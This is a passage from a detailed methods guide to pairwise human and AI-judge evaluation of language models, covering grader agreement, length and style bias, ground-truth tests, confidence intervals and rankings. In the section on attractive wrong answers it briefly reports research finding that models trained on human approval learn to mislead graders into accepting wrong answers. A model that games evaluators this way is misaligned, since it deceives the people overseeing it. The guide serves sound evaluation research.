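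| Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) | Responses to instructions | Students, two per pair | Separate label | 59%, chance-corrected 0.40 |
| Bamberger and colleagues (2026) | Persuasive arguments | 288 online participants | Not allowed | 56.0%, alpha 0.118 |
| MultiPref, analysed by Jha (2026) | Responses from six models | Two experts per pair | Separate label | 49.9% |
| Gienapp and colleagues (2025) | Answers written from search results | Five crowdworkers per pair | Neutral option | Alpha 0.19 |
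| Sencar and colleagues (2026) | Answers in Islamic traditions | Three scholars | "Tie" and "Both Fail" | Fleiss' kappa 0.14 |
| History: papers from 2022 to 2024 cited by Jin and colleagues | Model responses | Various | Various | 60–75% |

The rows can't be ranked directly because they treat ties differently. Dsouza and Kovatchev's figure is 59% and GDPval's is 70.8%, but on another 22% of Dsouza and Kovatchev's pairs only one grader had a preference. Counting each of those pairs as half an agreement raises their figure to 70%, practically the same as that of the GDPval experts. Excluding ties would make it about 72%.

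The choice of pairs also affects how often graders agree. Jin and colleagues drew their responses from 65 models, the largest over 400 times the size of the smallest. They picked responses that differed from one another, so many of their pairs were probably easy to grade. The arguments about plastics differed much less, because they all came from one system and supported the same side of one question.

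### What low agreement can mean

Graders usually disagree because they are careless, the instructions are vague, the responses are nearly equal in quality, or the graders' tastes differ. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but the agreement figure alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

A careless grader tends to disagree with everyone else. In *TaP*, the first student agreed with six AI judges on 74% to 80% of pairs, while the second agreed with them on 83% to 90%. The AI judges agreed with one another on about 90% of pairs or more. The first student may have been less careful than the second, or may have had different priorities from the AI judges. Check items and repeated pairs can distinguish between these explanations.

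If the contested pairs suggest that an instruction is vague, such as the one on refunds, the evaluator can rewrite it and have the graders label new pairs. If agreement rises on refunds and stays the same elsewhere, the old wording was probably at fault. Regrading the old pairs would give weaker evidence, because the graders may remember what they discussed.

When responses are nearly equal, many disagreements are between a tie and a preference (38 of the 72 in the example), and most of the preferences are slight. Low agreement of this kind partly reflects how close the systems are in quality. As both models in a comparison improve, their obvious failures disappear, and agreement can fall even though the graders are just as good. An evaluator who sees agreement drop from one year to the next should have the graders relabel some of the old pairs before concluding that the graders have become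 worse.

When graders repeat their own labels reliably and pass the check items but still disagree with each other, the most likely cause is a difference in taste. For example, one grader may want a warm reply to a complaint and another a short one. If the aim is to learn what customers like, the evaluator should report the split between graders as part of the result.

More graders can still give a stable average in such cases. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of *k* labels as *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one label, measured by alpha. The participants who compared arguments about plastics had an alpha of only 0.118, but the average of labels from 58 of them has an estimated reliability of about 0.89, compared with 0.21 for the average of two.

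## Testing the labels against known right answers

The average of 58 people's labels can be very stable and still favour the worse response, because all 58 may share the same mistaken standard. An evaluator can detect this only by comparing the labels with known right answers. The check items used to screen individual graders do this on a small scale. With 100 or more pairs whose right answers are known, an evaluator can estimate how often the grading as a whole is right.

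### Where a right answer can come from

The most direct source of known right answers is questions whose answers someone can check. The evaluator pairs a correct response with a wrong one and counts how often graders pick the correct one. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) built 604 such pairs to test AI judges, most of them from 160 questions that financial professionals had written and solved. One question concerns a two-year telephone lease that starts on 1 April 2023, with $3,000 due at once and $9,000 at the end of each year. The lease costs $10,500 a year, so the correct cost for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A wrong response that gave the $3,000 actually paid would still look sensible.

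Pairs like this test only whether graders recognise a correct answer, so graders who do well on them may still judge tone or clarity poorly. The pairs can also be too easy, because the two responses came from different models and, as Krumdick and colleagues point out, often differed a lot in quality.

When nobody can check the answer, an evaluator can make one response worse on purpose, for example by using vaguer instructions or planting a fault. Planting a wrong price is a dependable way to establish which response graders should prefer. Telling the model to write a weaker memo is less dependable, because the model may not follow the instruction, or may change something superficial that graders notice without judging quality.

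A later outcome can also decide which response was better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, considered asking lawyers which of two briefs the winning side had filed, but rejected the idea because strong briefs lose when the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic. If the better brief won only 60% of cases, a perfect grader would match the outcome only 60% of the time. Replies to customers have a further problem because the company can send only one of the two, so nobody learns how the customer would have reacted to the other. Sending each model's replies to a random half of the customers would show which model leads to fewer complaints, but not which reply was better in any particular pair.

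### Thirty legal tasks at three levels of quality

Yang and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of responses to 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause to favour the client. The tasks came from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate 50 versions of each task at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", with instructions that raised or lowered six qualities together, including precision, completeness and nuance. They kept the differences modest so that the comparisons would not be trivial. In a check, GPT-5.4 rated excellent above good in 69 of 100 pairs and good above intermediate in 67 of 100.

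The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one version at each of the three levels and either compared all three pairs or scored each version with a rubric, an expert-written list of points to award and deduct. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next. They made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
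|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order after pooling | 91% | 57% |
| Average rank correlation after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A single comparison was right only two-thirds of the time, but pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task gave nearly the intended ranking. Each task and pair of levels had 17 comparisons on average. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time, close to the 91% in the table. Pooling did little for the rubric scores because most of the criteria did not separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared versions from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

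Pooling the lawyers' judgments doesn't remove a preference they share, and a preference for longer documents is an obvious possibility. In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level version was also longer. Always picking the longer document would therefore have scored 99.3%, so the lawyers were plainly not choosing by length alone, but length may still have helped them.

To measure the role of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to return for 300 more comparisons. Each lawyer saw excellent versions from earlier pairs again, now paired with new weaker versions. The old weaker versions had been shorter than the excellent ones, and the new ones were longer by about the same amount. The lawyers chose the excellent version 70.3% of the time when it was longer and 43.7% of the time when it was shorter. As with the order of A and B, half the sum, 57.0%, is the win rate with length balanced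 out, and half the difference, 13.3 points, is the part associated with length. That part is about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. With only 12 lawyers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

Some of those 13.3 points may reflect real quality, since a longer legal memo often covers more, and rewriting a weak memo at greater length may have improved it. Yang and colleagues therefore avoid calling the whole effect a bias. But 57.0% is only 2.8 points above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The comparison is rough, because the 300 pairs were not a random sample and rubric scores may also have gained from length, but it makes pairwise grading's lead look less secure than it does in the table.

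The seven lawyers with at least 20 years in practice matched the intended order in 55.7% of comparisons, while the three with three years or less matched it in 74.6%. These groups are tiny, but if the difference is real, either the senior lawyers were worse judges or the "excellent" memos were not what an experienced lawyer wants. Comparing their choices with the intended order can't show which, because the intended order is itself in doubt.

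### Working out accuracy from agreement

An evaluator without ground truth can try to infer accuracy from how often graders agree. Suppose there are two options, one of them right, and each grader is right with probability *a*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

*A* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Multiplying out gives 2*a*² − 2*a* + 1 = *A*, and solving for *a* gives

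*a* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2.

The equation has a second solution, with a minus sign before the root, because two graders who are right 20% of the time agree as often as two who are right 80% of the time. To choose between the solutions, the evaluator has to assume that graders do better than chance.

Agreement of 60% implies an accuracy of 72%, and agreement of 80% implies 89%. The estimate is very sensitive to small changes when agreement is low. A rise in agreement from 50% to 55% raises the estimated accuracy from 50% to 66%. In the 200-pair example, agreement was 77.0% without ties, so each grader would be right on about 87% of those pairs.

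*JudgmentBench* has both an intended order and a measured agreement rate, so the agreement predicted from accuracy can be compared with the measured rate. If graders err independently, an accuracy of 0.669 predicts agreement of 0.669² + 0.331², or 55.7%. Yang and colleagues found that 55.3% of choices matched between lawyers who had judged the same task and the same two levels.

The conditions suited the formula unusually well. The lawyers mostly saw different versions of the documents, so the same persuasive paragraph could rarely mislead two of them. If some tasks had misled most lawyers while others were easy, agreement would have been higher than predicted. A shared preference for length would also rarely have caused shared mistakes, because the longer document was almost always the "right" answer.

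The formula can fail badly when two graders see the same two responses, as they normally do. Suppose both are right on 70% of pairs, both are wrong on 10%, and exactly one is right on the other 20%. Their average accuracy is 80%, and they agree on 80% of pairs. From that agreement, the formula estimates their accuracy at 89%, nine points too high. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only 68% of pairs.

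These numbers could arise if about 11% of pairs contained a wrong answer as attractive as the right answers are in the other pairs. Each grader would then pick the wrong answer on those pairs 89% of the time. The 89% from the formula would correctly measure how reliably the graders follow their shared taste, not how often they are right.

Agreement limits how accurate graders can be on average. When two graders disagree, at most one of them is right, so if they agree on a fraction *A* of pairs, their average accuracy cannot exceed *A* + (1 − *A*)/2. For the 200 pairs, with 64% agreement, the limit is 82%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related limit for groups, assuming that one grader being right never makes another less likely to be right. As the group grows, this limit approaches the square root of the average agreement, or 80% for graders who agree 64% of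 the time. Agreement does not guarantee a minimum accuracy, as the loan example showed.

With four or more graders, an evaluator can partly test for shared mistakes. If mistakes are independent and equally likely whichever option is right, the rate *A*₁₂ at which graders 1 and 2 agree is related to their accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ by 2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1). Three graders give three such equations, enough to solve for all three accuracies. With a fourth grader, the evaluator can estimate grader 1's accuracy from three different trios, and the estimates should match if both assumptions hold. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) tries a more general form of this idea on groups of four automatic classifiers. The trios gave consistent answers when the classifiers' errors were nearly uncorrelated and conflicting answers when the correlations were large.

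Suppose four graders are each right 80% of the time, and any two of them agree on 68% of pairs, except graders 1 and 2, who both prefer long replies and agree on 80%. Grader 1's estimated accuracy is 89% when calculated from the agreement rates among graders 1, 2 and 3, but 80% when calculated from those among graders 1, 3 and 4. This mismatch reveals the shared preference. But if all four prefer long replies and any two of them agree on 80% of pairs, every trio gives an estimate of 89%, though their true accuracy is still 80%. No calculation on the labels alone can detect this error, because graders who all choose the same wrong answers produce the same labels that good graders would produce if those answers were right.

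### When the wrong answer is the more attractive one

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined weaker models trained to copy ChatGPT's answers. The models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. Crowdworkers rated them as competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted automatic tests found that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well.

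*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on human approval can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reported that non-experts found even low-accuracy AI answers valid and trustworthy, and often said they would follow the harmful advice in them.

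In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants reviewed a person's and an AI model's comments on the same text. When they rated the comments sentence by sentence, they agreed with each set 72.3% of the time. But when asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% chose the person's. The researchers attributed the difference to style and structure. That explanation is consistent with the results, though the AI's comments may also have been better in some way that the sentence ratings missed.

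In *WebCraftBench* (2026), an automated test of web applications, human graders preferred an application that had a polished interface but crashed when used for its main purpose over a plainer one that worked. Six people had reviewed and corrected the votes before the comparison with the automated scores, so review does not reliably catch such mistakes. Among the 50 pairs with the largest gaps in automated score, this was the only one where the human label and the scores disagreed.

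Studies of citations suggest that graders penalise the errors they can see with the knowledge and time they have, and judge the rest by appearance. Miroyan and colleagues found that irrelevant citations impressed Search Arena users. They did not impress the researchers recruited by Zhao and colleagues, who presumably knew the literature. Length also swayed the researchers less than half as much as it swayed the Search Arena users. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list, and they preferred fewer citations in total. Graders can see such a mismatch on the page, but they usually have to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant.

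A cleaner measurement needs the same right and wrong answers in different styles. RM-Bench, a test for automated judges, includes a concise, a detailed and a heavily formatted version of each answer. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, ran it on 500 prompts with three AI judges. The judges included JEV, a cheap service that returns only a verdict and probabilities, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preferences.

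| AI judge | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.3% | 91.8% | 90.1% |
| JEV | 89.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 91.9% | 87.3% | 70.6% |

Style hardly affected GPT-6 Astra's score, while Skywork's fell 21 points between the first column and the last. An evaluator who used only pairs in which the right answer was also the more elaborate one would have ranked Skywork first. *JudgmentBench* has this weakness because its better documents were nearly always longer. The results in the table don't measure human graders, but the design would work just as well with them.

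### Rankings that track accuracy anyway

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, June 2026) found that preference rankings are a good guide to accuracy, even if graders often reward appearance. Remeli and Hardt took five benchmarks with known answers, covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, school mathematics, short factual questions and mixed reasoning. They removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions, collected free-form answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark, and had a judge compare the answers in pairs without seeing the right one. They then used the verdicts to rank the models and compared this ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

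On four of the benchmarks, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.9 and ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they ordered 20% of pairs differently. The judge on SimpleQA, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. When it marked each answer separately as right or wrong, the share of misordered pairs rose to 38.2%, so comparing answers worked much better than marking them for a judge that knew few of the answers.

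All of the judges were AI models, and the prompt asked which answer they were more confident was correct, a narrower question than which answer is better. The study is therefore good evidence that pairwise comparison can recover accuracy, but weak evidence that people's preferences do.

Appearance did little damage even though it affected the judge's choices. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could choose only on other qualities. One was what Remeli and Hardt call echo, where a model repeats itself after giving its final answer. They added repetition to one answer in each of 500 pairs and had OpenAI's o3 judge them. Its chance of choosing answer A was 65% without the repetition, 29% when A had it and 81% when B had it. When only one answer was correct, the repetition had no clear effect. Models that repeated themselves also tended to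 be less accurate, so the judge's preference for answers without repetition pushed the ranking in the right direction.

Graders' preference for appearance does more harm when the systems are close in accuracy. Suppose a new model answers 60% of questions correctly, an old one independently answers 55% correctly, and graders pick the correct answer 80% of the time when only one of the two is correct. Only the new model is right on 27% of pairs, only the old one is right on 22%, and both are right or both wrong on the other 51%.

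| Accuracy of the new and old models | New model's win rate if graders split the other pairs evenly | If graders choose it on 45% of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 51.5% | 49.0% |
| 80% and 40% | 62.0% | 59.8% |

The same slight dislike of the new model's style reverses the result of the first comparison and barely affects the second. Remeli and Hardt's models spanned a wide range, and they had removed models within one percentage point of another in accuracy, although they report that this had limited impact on the correlations. They did not test models trained to win comparisons, and the results of Wen and colleagues suggest that these are the models whose answers look more accurate than they are.

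### Errors in the reference labels

A grader who disagrees with the ground truth is not always the one at fault. Li and colleagues had a member of their team re-judge 163 items from three public benchmarks without seeing the supplied labels or the AI judges' verdicts. On each item JEV, GPT-6 Astra or both had contradicted the supplied label. HaluEval asks whether a piece of evidence supports an answer, and RewardBench and JudgeBench ask which of two responses is better. These were the results for the 55 items that both AI judges had supposedly got wrong:

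| Benchmark | Items | Supplied label right | AI judges right | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| RewardBench | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| JudgeBench | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

On HaluEval, nearly all the apparent mistakes were errors in the benchmark. The main problem on JudgeBench was that some pairs had no single right answer. The reviewers found both responses acceptable in six of the ten unclear pairs.

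Correcting 28 of the 240 HaluEval labels under review (12%) changed which judge scored higher. On the original labels, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7%. On the corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 98.3%. A grader who made no mistakes would score 88% on the original labels, and a grader could score higher than that only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels.

Li and colleagues' re-check covered only labels that an AI judge had disputed, plus 20 control items, so it would have missed most errors that both AI judges shared with the benchmark. The second reader was an AI model, and an author who knew the overall results so far settled the 39 items on which the two readers disagreed. The readers agreed well on HaluEval (kappa 0.81) but poorly on RewardBench (0.29), so the HaluEval corrections are much more convincing than the five on RewardBench.

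Reference answers written by AI models need particular care. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's reference answers to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or supported by invalid reasoning. Human experts had difficulty too. Three people marked each of 1,200 responses, and on 14% they reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure, even though the financial questions were written to have unambiguous answers. Krumdick and colleagues left those responses out, which is sensible for a test of correctness but removes the hardest cases and makes every judge look better.

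A wrong reference answer does the most harm when graders can see it, because both graders of a pair are then likely to make the same mistake. Showing graders the reference, as Sun and colleagues did, helps when it is right. Krumdick and colleagues measured how references affect AI judges by giving them different ones for questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The judges' agreement with the human experts (kappa) was 0.69 with a reference written by a person, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

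### A test set for the customer replies

For the customer replies, the evaluator could take 100 accurate replies and make a copy of each with one planted mistake, such as an old price or an invented refund policy. The accurate reply should be longer and tidier in half of the pairs, and the faulty reply in the other half. Two people who know the company's policies should then label the pairs independently, without being told where the mistakes are. If they disagree with each other or with the intended label on any pair, the evaluator should fix or remove that pair before the graders see it.

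The accuracy on each half matters more than the overall figure. Suppose graders choose the accurate reply in 92% of pairs when it is more polished and in 70% when the faulty reply is more polished. Their overall accuracy is 81%, but polish moves it 11 points either way. With 50 pairs in each half, that 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the new model writes more polished replies than the old one, its win rate may include pairs it should have lost.

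When most graders disagree with an item's known answer, the evaluator should recheck the item before blaming them. The evaluator should also recheck a random sample of the items they got right, because rechecking only the failures would favour the graders. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the models' own, so it helps to include confirmed mistakes from past replies as well.

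## Drawing a conclusion about two systems from the final labels

After adjudication, the 200 pairs have 104 labels for X, 72 for Y and 24 ties. X's win rate is 58.0% if a tie counts as half a win (116 ÷ 200) and 59.1% if ties are excluded (104 ÷ 176). These figures are exact for these 200 pairs, but the company wants to know how X would do on the messages its customers will send next year, and a different 200 messages would have given somewhat different figures.

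### An interval and a test

The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the 59.1% win rate runs from 51.7% to 66.1%. It contains every true win rate that a test at the 5% level would not reject, given 104 wins out of 176. The textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives almost the same range, 51.8% to 66.4%.

The textbook and Wilson intervals differ more when the sample is small and the results are one-sided. If X won all ten pairs, the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%, and Wilson's from 72% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions with true scores anywhere between 0 and 100%. The textbook 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Much of that shortfall probably came from true scores near 0 or 100%, so either method will do for a close contest over a few hundred pairs.

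Wilson's formula doesn't work with half wins, so the interval for the 58.0% comes from the standard deviation of the pairs' scores (1, 0.5 or 0). That standard deviation is 0.46, which gives a standard error of 0.46 ÷ √200, or 3.3 points, and an interval of 51.6% to 64.4%.

The sign test gives the probability, *p*, that a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 104 to 72. It leaves out ties because they favour neither side. A fair coin tossed 176 times gives 88 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6, so 104 is 2.4 standard deviations above average and *p* is about 0.016 (0.02 if computed exactly). If the systems were equally good, roughly one evaluation in 60 would show a gap at least this large in either direction.

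A standard test for two separate groups is the wrong way to compare X's 52% with Y's 36%, because both shares come from the same pairs and Y cannot win a pair that X wins. That test would give a *p* of about 0.001.

### Pairs that share a prompt or a grader

These calculations treat every pair as independent evidence. Suppose instead that the 200 pairs come from 50 customer messages, and that both models answered each message four times. If X gets the refund policy wrong, it will probably lose all four pairs on a refund message, and the last three losses add little information.

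With *m* pairs per prompt and a correlation *r* between the results within a prompt, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

For four pairs and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so the 200 pairs are worth about 105 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, or about 1.38, the interval widens to roughly 49% to 69%, and *p* rises to about 0.08. The same labels no longer show convincingly that X is better.

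*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to estimate the effect of correlation between pairs from the same prompt. In a slightly simplified version, the evaluator subtracts the average score from each pair's score, adds up the differences within each prompt, and squares each prompt's total. The evaluator then adds up the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of pairs to get the standard error. In Miller's analysis of results from Anthropic's models, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H.

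Resampling whole prompts, with the same steps as for kappa, serves the same purpose with less algebra. Resampling individual pairs would ignore the grouping by prompt and overstate the precision again. Neither method is reliable with very few prompts, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were also too narrow on small data sets.

Labels from the same grader also form a cluster, usually a much larger one. If ten people each label 20 pairs once, a correlation of only 0.05 within a grader's labels multiplies the variance by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. A slight leaning in each grader therefore increases the variance about as much as a strong similarity among four replies to one message. The evaluator can resample graders as well as prompts when the pool is large, but with few graders it is more informative to leave out each grader's pairs in turn and see whether the winner changes.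 If the same two people grade everything, the evaluator should report that the interval accounts for variation across new prompts but not across new graders.

### How many pairs to collect

An evaluator should work out the sample size before grading starts. The usual aim is an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. For a true win rate *p*, without ties, the number of pairs needed is about

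((0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − 0.5))².

The table adds the extra pairs needed if 12% are ties, as in the example, and if each prompt supplies four pairs with a correlation of 0.3.

| True win rate | Pairs with a winner | All pairs, with 12% ties | All pairs, four per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 220 | 420 |
| 55% | 780 | 890 | 1,690 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 5,600 | 10,600 |

The gap in the last row is about the size implied by the 12-point Elo difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so no ordinary human evaluation would determine which of two models this close is better.

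With 176 decided pairs, the example had about a 76% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, but only about a 26% chance of detecting one of 55%. A small study can also exaggerate the difference between systems. X needed to win at least 102 of the 176 pairs, or 58%, for a significant result, so if its true win rate is 55%, any significant result in its favor overstates its lead.

*evalci* (2026) describes free software for this kind of planning. The software's formula is for comparing two separate accuracy scores, so planning for a win rate requires the version above.

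### What wrong labels do to a win rate

So far the labels have counted as correct. Suppose each final label is right with probability *a*, whichever system deserves the pair, and X deserves a share *w* of the pairs. X then collects the pairs it deserves and graders get right, plus the pairs Y deserves and graders get wrong:

measured win rate = *aw* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) = 50% + (2*a* − 1)(*w* − 50%).

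The second form shows that errors pull the result towards 50%. If X should win 65% of pairs, it wins 62% when labels are 90% accurate and 59% when they are 80% accurate. The better system still leads on average, but the smaller gap is harder to detect. The evaluator needs roughly 1/(2*a* − 1)² times as many pairs as with error-free labels, which is 1.6 times at 90% accuracy and 2.8 times at 80%.

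Errors that favour one system are more dangerous. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses a more general formula for AI judges that applies equally to people. Let *s* be the share of X's deserved wins that graders recognise, and *t* the same share for Y. Then

measured win rate = *ws* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *t*).

In the invented test of customer replies with planted mistakes, graders chose the accurate reply in 92% of pairs when it was more polished, and in 70% when the faulty reply was more polished. Suppose X always writes the more polished reply and the final labels have the same error rates, so *s* is 0.92 and *t* is 0.70. If X deserves to win only 45% of the pairs, its measured win rate is 0.45 × 0.92 + 0.55 × 0.30, or 58%. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that X is the better system, and collecting more pairs would increase confidence in that conclusion.

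Solving the formula for *w* gives a correction:

*w* = (measured win rate + *t* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *t* − 1).

Applying it to the 59.1% gives an estimated true win rate of 47% for X. But each error rate was estimated from only 50 test pairs, and including that uncertainty widens the interval to about 30% to 64%, so the evaluator could not say which system was better. The original interval of 51.7% to 66.1% looked much more precise because it ignored this kind of error.

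A real judge's accuracy can differ this much between the two sides. In one comparison involving Claude 4 in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with 81% of the human verdicts for one side and 50% of those for the other. Its raw win rates overstated how often people preferred Claude 4 Opus, and the correction above produced intervals too wide to be useful.

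An evaluator can also go wrong when a judge marks two models' answers as right or wrong and both models' scores are corrected with the same error rates. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as *s* + *t* − 1, where *s* and *t* are now the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge marks correctly, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. On biology questions, the AI judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. When the judge's quality differs this much between models, using the same error rates for both can rank the worse model higher with apparent confidence, as happened in Fiedler's biology data. The check items should therefore include mistakes typical of each system, and the evaluator should estimate error rates for each system separately.

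### The same pairs under other rules

Recalculating the win rate under several reasonable rules shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. All of these figures exclude ties:

| Labels used | X wins | Y wins | X's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final labels | 104 | 72 | 59.1% | 51.7–66.1% |
| Grader 1 alone | 100 | 68 | 59.5% | 52.0–66.7% |
| Grader 2 alone | 96 | 70 | 57.8% | 50.2–65.1% |
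| Pairs on which the graders agreed | 70 | 44 | 61.4% | 52.2–69.8% |
| Pairs the adjudicator decided | 34 | 28 | 54.8% | 42.5–66.6% |

X leads in every row, so the winner does not depend on the rule. The adjudicated pairs alone would not show a difference, but only 62 of them have a winner.

Larger gaps between the rows would need an explanation. If X won 66% of pairs according to grader 1 but 51% according to grader 2, the result would depend on whom the evaluator had hired, and the evaluator would need more graders. If X won 61% of the agreed pairs but 35% of the adjudicated ones, either the adjudicator favours Y or Y is better on difficult pairs. A second, blind adjudicator could help to show which. The evaluator should choose the main rule before seeing the results, and publish the results under the other rules beside it.

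The agreed pairs are easier than the contested ones, so counting only the agreed pairs can change which system wins. Suppose X wins 26 of 40 agreed pairs because it is friendlier, while Y should win 38 of the 60 contested pairs because it gets small details right. X's win rate is then 65% on the agreed pairs but 48% overall.

Dropping pairs on which the graders disagree exaggerates a lead even when all pairs are equally hard. If two graders each independently pick X 60% of the time on every pair, both pick X on 36% of pairs and both pick Y on 16%. X then wins 36 ÷ 52, or 69%, of the agreed pairs. With three such graders, the majority would pick X on 65% of all pairs. A report can legitimately give either this figure or the 60% share of individual judgments that favour X, but readers need to know which one it gives.

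### More than two systems

With several systems, each has usually met different opponents, so their raw win rates are not comparable. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives every system a single score. The probability that system *i* beats system *j* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of *i* − score of *j*)).

A system that scores 0.5 more than another should beat it 62% of the time, and one that scores 1.0 more should win 73%. Software finds the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Chatbot Arena's version counts a tie as one win for each system and an outright win as two wins for the winner. A single score per system can't describe a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which could happen if one is accurate, another brief and the third friendly.

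Comparing many systems also raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false winners on average. *evalci* applies standard corrections across every comparison, including those a researcher might leave out of a report.

The top of such a ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In the first version, which left out ties, removing 9 of 39,716 Chatbot Arena votes (0.02%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview. In the current version, which includes ties as Chatbot Arena does, removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) is enough. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

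Huang and colleagues deliberately removed the votes that most affected the ranking, so losing two random votes would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the two leading models were nearly tied. Basketball rankings are also sensitive to a few results, even though those results don't depend on graders' opinions. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA results swapped the top two teams.

Changing the leader on MT-Bench required dropping 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.74%). Huang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the benchmark's expert graders and carefully written prompts, but a bigger gap between the top two models would also make the leader harder to change. In the first version of their paper, the leader won 63% of its direct contests with the runner-up on MT-Bench and 55% on Chatbot Arena.

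Confidence intervals don't entirely solve the problem, since some leaderboards whose intervals supported a single leader also lost that leader after a few comparisons were removed. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from earlier work that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data overturns it. In the 200-pair example, removing seven of X's wins (3.5% of the pairs) would raise *p* above 0.05, and removing 33 would put Y ahead.

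### What to report

Published human evaluations often omit the details a reader needs for any of these checks. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from leading language-technology conferences, all using people to judge longer texts, for 20 details of each evaluation. The median paper gave seven. Only 9% reported a standard error, confidence interval or similar statistic, about 30% explained how disagreements were settled, and none had calculated the sample size in advance. The median sample was 170 items, slightly fewer than a pairwise study needs to detect a 60% win rate.

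Mei and colleagues counted a detail as reported if a paper mentioned it at all, however vaguely, so these figures make the papers' reporting look more complete than it was. Their example paragraph of good reporting misstates agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, while their methods section gives 81%.

*From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an estimate that researchers could repeat only about 5% of human evaluations from public information alone. Even well-controlled repetitions can disagree. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) examined three evaluations that two other teams had each repeated with closely matched procedures. In each case, one repetition closely matched the original and the other contradicted it. Huidrom and Belz picked these cases because the repetitions conflicted, so the cases don't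 show how often repetitions conflict. In one case, the script for the original scores was missing, and two teams that rewrote it got different results from the same raw responses.

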